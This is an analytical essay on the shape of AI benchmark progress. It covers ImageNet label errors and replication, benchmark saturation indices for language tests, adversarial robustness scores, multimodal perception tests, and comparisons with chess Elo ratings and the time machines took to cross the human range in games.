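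A panel of five researchers reviewed the network's 676 apparent mistakes, in one case using a bridge in the background to identify a yellow car as a taxi. They decided that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. They rated about 40% of the 378 real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the network classified a piece of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

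A second system, Greedy Soups, had a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%. By that measure it made 13% fewer errors than the first system, but the same kind of review found only 249 real mistakes, 34% fewer. At this level, much of the progress does not show up in top-1 accuracy.

This concerns two later systems that were already close to 90%, so it doesn't contradict the ReaL results. It also depends on a careful review of every disputed answer. Without that review, a better system loses credit for correct answers that no earlier system had given.

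Researchers who build harder tests by collecting the images that systems get wrong also collect mislabeled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced more than 5,000 images in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, back to the ImageNet validation set. Judged by the 2026 labels, 32% of those images had no correct label.

There is still room for real improvement. On the 28,685 images for which Volkov and colleagues found only one valid label, matching the original, EVA-02 was wrong 3.1% of the time and EfficientNetV2, an older network, 6.2%. Vasudevan and colleagues gathered 68 images on which at least three of four strong systems had made a major mistake. CoCa, whose fine-tuned version they had not used to choose the images, got 42 right.

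### A fresh test set

Years of tuning to one test could have inflated scores. That wouldn't flatten the curve directly, but if many of the gains before 2015 had come from such tuning, the later slowdown might only mean that this source of gains had run out.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes the most direct check, a new test set built by Recht and colleagues. They gathered pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, uploaded around the same time as the originals. They asked online workers the original labeling question about each picture, then selected 10,000 whose labels the workers had confirmed about as often as those of the old images. Since no one had tuned a system to the new images, any advantage from tuning to the original test set should disappear.

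Accuracy fell on the new images, but the order of the systems hardly changed:

| System | Old test | New test | Rank, old | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

With 10,000 images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop. Tuning to the old test doesn't explain the drop either, because the better systems lost slightly less. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

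That slope of 1.1 slightly overstates progress on the new test, because the harder test puts systems closer to the steep middle of the S-curve. In log-odds, the gain from AlexNet to PNASNet was 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new ones. At most about a tenth of the improvement was therefore specific to the old test, and a wider spread of difficulty among the new images could explain even that.

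Recht and colleagues note that their test can't rule out a form of over-fitting that lowers every system's accuracy by the same amount. But harder pictures explain most of the drop. When the researchers chose the pictures that workers had confirmed most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained how harder pictures got into the new test set. Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers to check each picture, so some doubtful pictures got high confirmation rates by luck. The fresh Flickr pool contained many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so a Flickr picture with the same confirmation rate as an ImageNet picture was probably less clear. With 40 workers per picture, the average confirmation rate was 85% for the old pictures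 and 81% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

The slowdown appears on the new images too. Log-odds on them rose by 0.95 in the three years from AlexNet to ResNet-152, but by only 0.25 in the next three, from ResNet-152 to PNASNet, which Recht and colleagues treat as the state of the art in 2018. This slowdown can't have come from running out of gains from over-fitting, because there were no such gains on the new images.

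### The end of the contest

The organisers held the last ImageNet contest in 2017. By then it was a poor way to tell the leading teams apart, since chance could have decided the order of the top three in 2016. That may be why they stopped. Another plausible reason is that winners had passed the usual human reference score by 2015.

Researchers had other tasks to work on. The ImageNet contest added locating objects in 2011 and full object detection in 2013. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues expected COCO, a set of 328,000 pictures with 2.5 million individually outlined objects, to become an important benchmark. More recently, general-purpose models have attracted much of the effort. GPT-5.4 gets only 73% on the original ImageNet labels, well below 2019 networks trained specifically for that benchmark.

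But people left the contest too late to have caused the first part of the slowdown. The number of entries peaked in 2016, just as progress slowed, and dropped in 2017, when the yearly gain partly recovered. These counts cover all the contest's tasks, so they only roughly measure the work on classification.

Researchers kept using ImageNet afterwards. Volkov and colleagues call top-1 accuracy on the validation set the most widely reported measure in visual recognition, and note that virtually every recent paper on network design includes it. But reporting a score takes much less work than trying to break the record. A team may now use ImageNet to show that a new design works, then devote its largest training runs to something else.

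### Separating the causes

Isolating the effect of faulty labels would require rescoring the best systems of every year on one carefully relabelled test, with a panel reviewing all new answers. ReaL comes close to this up to 2019. For later years, the 2026 labels cover the right images, but the published comparison includes few systems and doesn't show the best results year by year.

If a curve flattened because researchers turned their attention elsewhere, there would be fewer serious attempts, but each would bring as much improvement as before. Testing this requires yearly figures for the computation and researcher time spent trying to raise ImageNet scores, excluding papers that merely report a score. An easier test would be to offer a new prize for the best network trained only on the contest's images. If scores then jumped after years of slow progress, neglect would be the likely explanation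 for the slowdown.

If gains shrink on clean labels while effort holds steady or grows, the remaining explanation is slower technical progress. This fits ImageNet between 2015 and 2019 fairly well. Top-1 gains shrank on the original labels, on ReaL and on newly collected images, while budgets grew and outside data became available. Part of the reason may be that the contest's 1.28 million training images limited accuracy, and better methods could raise that limit only slowly.

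From about 2020, faulty labels probably also became a major cause. When top-1 accuracy was near 90%, removing a third of a system's real mistakes raised its score by little more than one percentage point. It is unknown how much the loss of attention contributed in these later years.

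## Vision benchmarks that followed other shapes

ImageNet is one record among thousands, and it may not be typical. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered results on 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 of them in vision and the rest in language. Where there were enough results, they drew the record curves and sorted them by shape:

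| Shape | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | UCF101, on recognising human actions in video clips |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, on classifying protein structures |

The 1,079 curves come from 654 benchmarks, because one benchmark can have several scores. The published totals combine vision and language benchmarks. Most of the curves are probably from vision, since it accounts for two thirds of the benchmarks with results on at least three dates.

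None of the three shapes is an S-curve. That doesn't mean S-curves are rare, because an S-curve can land in any of the three groups, depending on which part of it the results cover. Suppose a score follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, and researchers record only a stretch of it:

| Stretch recorded | Share of the gain in the first half of the period | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 17% | Stagnation, then a burst |
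| 1% to 99% | 50% | Continuous growth |
| 50% to 99% | 83% | Early saturation |

ImageNet shows how loosely the survey's labels fit. The contest's winners made 83% of their total gain in the first four of seven years, which looks more like early saturation than the continuous growth the survey reports. The survey's label makes sense mainly because researchers kept setting new ImageNet records for years after the contest ended.

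### How far to trust the counts

The sorting method was a self-organising map, a small neural network that holds a few template curves. The program takes a record curve, finds the template most like it and shifts that template slightly towards the curve. After 50,000 rounds, each template resembles the average of the curves closest to it, and those curves form a cluster. Researchers have to choose the number of templates beforehand, so the survey doesn't prove that records come in exactly three kinds.

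Curves on different scales can't be compared directly, so Ott and colleagues expressed each improvement as a share of the whole climb:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}.$$

R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} is the previous record, A is the first result on the benchmark, and M is the last. The calculation removes all information about how high the scores are. A climb from 95% to 96% can have the same shape as one from 20% to 90%. A record that stops at 60% looks just like one that stops at 99%, so saturation and stagnation share a category.

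The last result also has a large influence on the curve's shape. If a record rises from 60% to 68% in four equal yearly steps, each step is a quarter of the climb and the curve is a straight line. If someone then reaches 90%, the four old steps shrink to 7% of the climb each and the new one takes up 73%, so the curve shows stagnation followed by a burst. A curve can also hide stagnation, because it ends at the last reported result and leaves out any years without progress after it. The survey has probably missed some stagnation for this reason.

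The sorting included only benchmarks with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 17% of the original collection. About half of the collection had results on fewer than three dates. The requirement excludes tests that the first two or three systems nearly solved and tests whose records stopped improving early, so it favours tests whose records were broken repeatedly.

An earlier version under the same title, by Barbosa-Silva, Ott and colleagues (2022), had very different results. It classified 70% of its 115 curves, all measured in accuracy, as early saturation or stagnation, 20% as continuous growth and 10% as a late burst. The final version had half the share of saturating curves and more than twice the share of bursts. Some of the change may come from adding other measures, since accuracy has to flatten near 100% and not every measure has such a limit. But the proportions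 clearly depend a lot on which curves are included.

The data are also biased at the start of the curves, because a benchmark enters only once someone reports a score, and by then researchers usually have a method that works to some extent. ImageNet's record, for example, began at 71.8%. The survey therefore misses the years when no system could do a task at all, and it undercounts curves with slow starts, which include both full S-curves and late bursts.

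Gaps in the data have the opposite effect, because a gradual climb with most of its steps missing looks like a few large jumps and would be mistaken for bursts. The scores came from Papers With Code, a website that tracked the best results on each test. Ott and colleagues checked its coverage on 20 datasets and estimated that it held about a third of the papers with record results. That estimate rests on only 14 such papers in a sample of 365, so the true coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

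The survey is hard to update because Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025 and the live tables of record results disappeared, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a competing tracker. Coursera notes that the old data remain public, so anyone can still recount the curves up to that point. In May 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) described a revival at a new address, with about 3,000 results so far.

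I would put little weight on the exact shares.

 

It is safer to conclude that no single shape dominates. For vision in particular, Ott and colleagues found a wide variety of patterns that no simple description covers. Examining a few tasks closely is more informative than looking at the totals.

### Object detection: a stall and a leap

Detection scores on PASCAL VOC barely rose between 2010 and 2012, and the small gains came mostly from combining existing systems. R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley released in late 2013, ended the stall. Its final version scored a mean average precision of 53.7% on the 2010 test, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier method.

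R-CNN starts with an older program that proposes about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It warps each region to a fixed size and passes it through a convolutional network. A simple classifier for each class then scores the result. The important step was training the network to classify ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures before adapting it to PASCAL, which alone was too small to train such a network. Detection therefore could not benefit from AlexNet's method until someone found a way to reuse what a network had learned from other data.

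ImageNet's own detection contest began in 2013, with 200 classes. The best mAP was 22.6% that year and 43.9% the next. The winners had more training data in 2014, but Russakovsky and colleagues were able to separate some of its effect from that of better methods, because the University of Amsterdam had tested its systems with different data. Their figures make a ladder from one record to the other:

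| System and training data | mAP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's 2013 method, 2013 detection data | 22.6% | – |
| Same method, larger 2014 detection data | 26.3% | 3.7 |
| Amsterdam's 2014 method, same data | 32.0% | 5.7 |
| Amsterdam's 2014 method, with classification images added | 35.4% | 3.4 |
| Google's GoogLeNet, also with classification images | 43.9% | 8.5 |

Along this route, extra data accounts for 7.1 of the 21.3 points and better methods for the other 14.2. Other teams gained less from data. The larger detection set added 3.1 points to R-CNN's score, and the classification images added 1.3 to NEC's, for a total of 4.4. Data therefore accounts for between a fifth and a third of the 21.3-point gain.

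R-CNN was also an intermediate step in the leap, reaching 31.4% with the 2013 detection data and the classification images. NEC's 2013 entry scored 20.9% with the same two kinds of data, so the new method itself added about ten points. By the 2014 contest, eight teams, including the Berkeley team behind R-CNN, listed its papers among their key references. The National University of Singapore, which won the track for supplied data with 37.2%, also built on R-CNN.

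Interest in detection also grew, as it had in classification after AlexNet. Eight teams had detection results in 2013, and at least 14 did in 2014. That growth may account for some of the 21-point gain, but hardly all of it.

The later winners reached 62.1%, 66.3% and 73.1%. The organisers replaced some of the test images along the way, and mAP isn't a share of correct answers, so log-odds are only a rough guide here. Even so, the yearly gains look remarkably like those in classification:

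| Year | Detection mAP | Gain in log-odds, detection | Gain in log-odds, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22.6% | – | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 43.9% | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 2015 | 62.1% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 66.3% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 73.1% | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Progress in both classification and detection slowed sharply in 2016. The classification winner was at 97% by then, where faulty labels might have limited further gains, but the detection winner was at 66%, so a ceiling is unlikely to explain the slowdown in detection. Detectors were built around classification networks, and the same advances helped both tasks. ResNet won both contests in 2015, and no network of 2016 brought a comparable improvement.

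Detection also had more room to improve because its classes differed so much in difficulty. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result any entry up to 2014 had achieved on each class. Average precision was 92.7% for butterflies but as low as 8.0% for the hardest classes, which included small, thin objects such as flutes and nails, and varied ones such as lamps and backpacks. In classification, accuracy was 59.0% on the worst class and 100% on 121 classes.

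### Pictures altered to deceive

A classifier that names nearly all of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly can fail on almost every one after someone alters them slightly. In the usual version of this test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person hardly notices. The attacker knows the network and looks for the change most likely to mislead it. The score is

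$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

where δ is the alteration and the other symbols have their earlier meanings. An image counts as correct only if no permitted alteration changes the answer. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so there are far too many alterations to try them all.

Researchers instead run a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, introduced in 2020. The measured score may overstate a system's robustness but can't understate it, because a better attack might find a harmful alteration that AutoAttack missed. A record score can therefore drop when someone retests an old system with a stronger attack. Madry and colleagues' 2017 training method scored 45.8% against the attack they used and 44.0% against AutoAttack.

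These are some of the leading AutoAttack scores, with older systems retested:

| Year of system | Accuracy on altered images | Log-odds | Gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | −0.24 | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Accuracy rose by about four points a year over the seven years, faster than ImageNet's recent progress. But it was in the middle of the scale, where the same gain in log-odds adds more points. In log-odds, it rose by 0.18 a year, a third of the rate of ImageNet's winners from 2011 to 2015.

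The usual defence multiplies the computation needed for training several times over, because the program has to search for a harmful alteration of each picture and then train the network to resist it. Robust networks also need far more pictures than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The 2019 system used half a million extra photographs, and the later leaders used millions of artificial ones.

The ceiling is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues, who achieved the 2024 score, found that some permitted alterations changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. They estimated that human accuracy on such pictures would level off at about 90%. The record was still far below that limit, so the slow progress after 2020 looks more like stagnation than saturation.

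### Questions that people find easy

Multimodal language models, general-purpose systems that accept pictures and text, still make mistakes on visual questions that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around such failures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

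The test has 544 questions, grouped in families of four closely related versions. Some questions include pictures and others are text only. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could solve it, and that a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd.

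The test is nearly saturated when models get a single try, with the five best of 18 answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. It is still useful when models must be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. Under that rule, the same five averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of the drop follows from all-or-nothing scoring, since a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get four independent answers all right in 85% to 92% of cases.

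Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though this is not a failure rate and depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. But Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason, which doesn't necessarily correct a misread picture, helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

It is hard to say how quickly models reached these scores. The models probably didn't start close to zero, because a question qualified even if only one model failed it once.

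Models have much more room to improve on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a harder test from the same month. The researchers collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly on their own, then discarded those that a model could answer without the picture, and then those that models already found easy. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the rest in at least one of three tries. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions, also the best result.

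The average hides large differences. GPT-6 Astra reached 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 31.7% in the category that includes counting. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gives a rough idea of how these abilities are changing:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Recognising objects, actions and colours | 38.3% | 66.7% | 28.4 | 1.17 |

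Counting seems to be falling further behind in percentage points, but the two improved equally in log-odds, as one would expect if counting were at an earlier point on a similar curve. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the choice of questions may have distorted the comparison. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models used to discard easy questions, its scores would be too low.

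Perception also limits models when they have to act on what they see. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive puzzles like the CAPTCHAs that websites use to block bots. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of the failures, reasoning errors 35.5%, and errors in carrying out the action 7.4%. The most common mistake was misjudging depth. Models also often misread the results of their own actions, so looking again didn't reliably correct an earlier misreading.

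### What separates fast curves from slow ones

How easy a task is for people doesn't reliably predict how fast the best benchmark score will rise. Machines learned to tell 120 breeds of dog apart years before they could count reliably. The spread of difficulty within a benchmark doesn't fully explain the pace either, since object detection improved very quickly in 2014 and 2015 even though some classes were far harder than others.

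A better predictor is whether developers can get many training examples close to what the test measures, or a network already trained on such examples. ImageNet came with more than a million labelled pictures. PASCAL had too few, and its record score stalled until R-CNN used a network trained on ImageNet. The score then rose without any change to PASCAL's pictures or scoring rule.

Two studies of 2025 models suggest that some perception tests are in a similar position. *HueManity* (2025) hid letters and digits in patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. Nine multimodal models did much worse than both people and a ResNet-50 trained for the task. ResNet-50 is a 2015 design, so machines could already learn the task. *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) found that neither examples in the prompt nor further training of a model's language part helped on the paper's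 visual tasks, but training the part that processes images led to rapid improvement.

Scores on such tests could therefore jump once developers train for them, much as detection scores did. The jump might be narrow, since a model trained on dot patterns may get better at those and still miscount mugs. Neither study establishes how far the training carries over.

Tests that use images altered by an attacker are different because they adapt to the system. Training on one kind of alteration helps only until the attacker finds another, and the score depends on the worst case for each picture. More data has also helped, but each gain has required a great deal of it. To a lesser degree, any benchmark adapts if its makers keep replacing solved questions with ones that current models fail. Its top score can stay low for years while the models improve.

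This explanation is based on a handful of tasks, and differences in research effort could account for part of the pattern. Classification and detection had yearly contests with dozens of teams, while far fewer groups have worked on altered images. The new perception tests don't yet have a curve of record scores over time. Running older models on HumanSightBench would produce one quickly, but its early scores would be too low because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models could already answer.

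## Whether the pattern holds outside vision

Language model tests are scored in percentages, so scores should flatten near the top, as they did on ImageNet. Chess ratings have no fixed maximum, and chess programs kept improving long after they passed the best human players. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of scoring from the systems' progress.

### Curves fitted to language tests

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three curves to the record scores that language models released between 2019 and 2025 set on five tests. The curves were a straight line, a logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling, and a Gompertz curve, which is a lopsided S-curve that is steepest about 37% of the way up instead of halfway.

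To compare them he used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower is better.

| Test | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Fitted ceiling of best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
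| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** | – |

If two models' AIC values differ by d, the data favour the model with the lower value by a factor of about e^(d/2). On GPQA Diamond, the logistic's AIC is 12.9 lower than the line's, a factor of more than 600. On MMLU, the gap is 1.1, a factor of 1.7, so the two are close to a tie. The two S-curves are nearly tied on every test, so the data can't show whether progress slows symmetrically.

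Even the GPQA result is weaker than it looks, because AIC tends to favor overly complicated curves when there are few data points. The usual correction adds 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of points. The logistic has five parameters and the line has three, counting the size of the random errors as one. With eight points, the correction adds 30 to the logistic's AIC and 6 to the line's, which leaves the line's lower by 11. After the correction, the line has the lower AIC on all five tests.

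That doesn't show that progress on GPQA is linear. The straight line's typical error was almost three times the logistic curve's, scores can't keep rising past 100%, and the correction is crude with so few points. But eight record scores are too few to establish an S-curve on GPQA, and the seven on MMLU are certainly too few.

The MATH result has a different problem, which is that the logistic's AIC was 7.5 points higher than the line's when the gap should be at most 4. The middle of a very tall logistic is almost straight, so a logistic can fit any data about as well as a line can, and its two extra parameters add only 4 points. Either Krakauer limited how tall the curve could be or the fitting program stopped before it found the best one. HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is impossible for a percentage score.

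The choice of data also makes a plateau harder to detect. Krakauer fitted only the record scores, so a year without a new record adds no point to the curve. He notes that developers often stop reporting scores on older tests, which leaves even fewer points where the curve would flatten.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

A flat top is easier to check than a whole curve, because it only requires the latest scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues did this for 60 language tests in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They took the five best scores on each test and asked whether the gap between first and fifth was large compared with the noise. With s₁ as the best score, s₅ as the fifth best and n as the number of questions, their saturation index is

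$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}.$$

If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As their scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The denominator is a standard error with one change. An ordinary standard error divides by n, but this one divides by its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this because the tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. Some made-up scores show the effect:

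| Best score | Fifth-best score | Questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 100 | 0.98 |
| 92% | 90% | 10,000 | 0.78 |
| 42% | 40% | 10,000 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the index classifies the test as highly saturated, but the test can still distinguish those models because, with 10,000 questions, a two-point gap is almost five ordinary standard errors.

The models in the third row fail most of the questions, yet their index is higher than that of the models at 90%, because chance has more influence on scores near the middle of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are bunched together below the ceiling. The index doesn't separate the two, because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. The 29 tests may include some of both.

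The count also depends on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. The order of the tests was much more stable, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The index is therefore safer for ranking tests by saturation than for concluding that about half of language tests are saturated.

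Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained a consistent predictor in a model that included the tests' other features. Larger tests had lower indexes, partly because of how the index is calculated, as the first two rows of the table show.

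Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help prevent saturation. Public and private tests had similar indexes, and Akhtar and colleagues advise test designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is very weak evidence against secrecy. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private tests could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

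Tests with open-ended answers had no clear advantage over multiple-choice tests either. Tests written by experts did better than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced tests were also older, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Faulty answer keys can create a plateau on language tests, as they can on ImageNet. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the benchmark's automatic checks rejected working repairs on many of the tasks that models often failed.

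### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has a limit at the same end of the scale as image recognition. Its usual score is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and a program writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has replaced one word and added another. That is two errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 33%. The error rate can't go below zero, but it can exceed 100% if the program adds enough extra words.

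In speech recognition, the transcript treated as correct comes from a person, who may mishear a mumbled word or leave out an "um". These errors limit the score, as wrong labels do on ImageNet, so gains in word error rate must shrink near that limit. This follows from the scoring rule, which doesn't determine how early progress on a speech benchmark would look.

### Chess on two scales

The rating system used in chess, called Elo, turns the results of games into a number for each player. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win:

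$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

The formula that converts a chess rating lead into an expected score is a logistic function with a base of 10. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Chess ratings are therefore a log-odds scale that players already use, and the same record can be plotted as ratings, which have no ceiling, or as expected scores, which cannot exceed 1.

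The ratings below come from a list published by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another. The last column applies the formula to a match with a player rated 2851. That was Garry Kasparov's peak rating, and the highest any human had reached when programs passed it.

| Year | Best program's rating | Expected score against a 2851 player |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 0.1% |
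| 1990 | 2138 | 2% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 4% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 20% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 57% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 90% |
| 2015 | 3334 | 94% |
| 2020 | 3573 | 98% |

The last column is an S-curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. The chess programs' ratings rose by an average of 54 points a year over the whole period, but someone who saw only the percentages might infer a breakthrough around 2005 and a stall after 2008.

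The ratings of the best chess programs did not rise perfectly evenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the trend from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest jump came after 2007, when the top rating rose by 303 points in a year, which was four years' worth of progress on top of that year's normal gain.

Part of the jump came from a faster computer, which the association introduced at about the same time as Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program. The average program on the list gained about 120 points then. Without those points, the jump would shrink to about two years.

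Hardware also helped keep the long-run trend steady. From 2001 to 2007, the leading programs all ran on the same type of computer, and the top rating rose by 38 points a year. On the next machine, from 2008 to 2016, it rose by only 16 a year. After 2020 it rose by only 13 points in three years, and the association discontinued the list at the end of 2023.

The recent slowdown could mean that chess has a ceiling too. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough, so even a perfect program couldn't beat a very strong one. He puts the highest possible rating at about 4000. The argument is sound if chess is a draw, but the number is only his estimate, and it depends on the rating list because each has its own scale. CCRL (2025), a rival list, already had a program at 4090 in Chess960, a version of the game with shuffled starting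 positions.

In 2007 researchers worked out how either side in draughts can force a draw from the start, so a program that follows their solution can't lose and has reached the game's limit. Chess also has a limit, but it is far enough above human play that programs could keep improving for many years after passing the best players.

### Decades to cross the human range

Machines crossed the human range on ImageNet in about three years. In games, AI Impacts found that it took decades:

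| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |

Most of the starting dates are rough. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts takes its starting date of 1957 from a graph whose sources it couldn't find. For draughts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies partly on a 1956 television demonstration of a program and a reported rise in IBM's share price after the company showed the program to shareholders. The page puts the crossing at more than 33 years if we accept only the firmer evidence that the program had passed beginner level by the early 1960s.

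The end dates also need care. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before any program had a higher rating than the best human. In draughts, the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. They drew six games before he withdrew because he was ill.

StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, is the weakest entry. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the beginner date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, but that player had placed only about 13th in that year's championship standings. The dates also come from different games, since AlphaStar played the sequel. The 20 years are therefore the time from beginner to high professional level across two games, which may be less than the time needed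 to pass the best players.

The chess figures suggest that games took so much longer because human skill spans a wider range and programs improved more slowly. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the highest on record. That range of 2,082 points, or 12 units of log-odds, is about eight times the 1.47 units between the median untrained person and Karpathy on ImageNet. Chess programs improved by about 0.31 units a year, about half the rate of 0.56 for ImageNet's winners from 2011 to 2015.

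The comparison is rough, because the odds of beating an opponent don't measure the same thing as the odds of labelling a picture correctly. But it fits how much the people had practised. Chess champions train for most of their lives, while Karpathy practised on 500 pictures. Machines might have needed longer to catch up with someone who had spent twenty years learning ImageNet's classes.

A long crossing can still include sudden gains. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and that a new version announced in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 363 points, or nearly seven years of progress at the average pace in chess. Games between two related programs may exaggerate the difference, but the improvement was clearly large.

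Go's earlier record is too poor to show whether progress was steady. Grace cites David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, as warning that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. Later results come from very different computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, an event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo's match in October 2015 used 1,202 processors. Some of the apparent improvement between those dates therefore came from more powerful hardware.

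### A stall and a leap in eye scans

Medical imaging is a form of vision, but its tests require a diagnosis instead of an object's name. The best-documented case is diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye, which doctors diagnose from photographs. A system's sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. A system can raise either one by flagging more or fewer eyes, but doing so lowers the other. Adding the log-odds of the two gives a single measure of performance on both.

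The rates below come from Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The last column is calculated from them.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automated system, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 3.7 |
| 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% | 3.8 |
| Earlier 2016 system | 93.8% | 72.2% | 3.7 |
| Google, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 6.3 |
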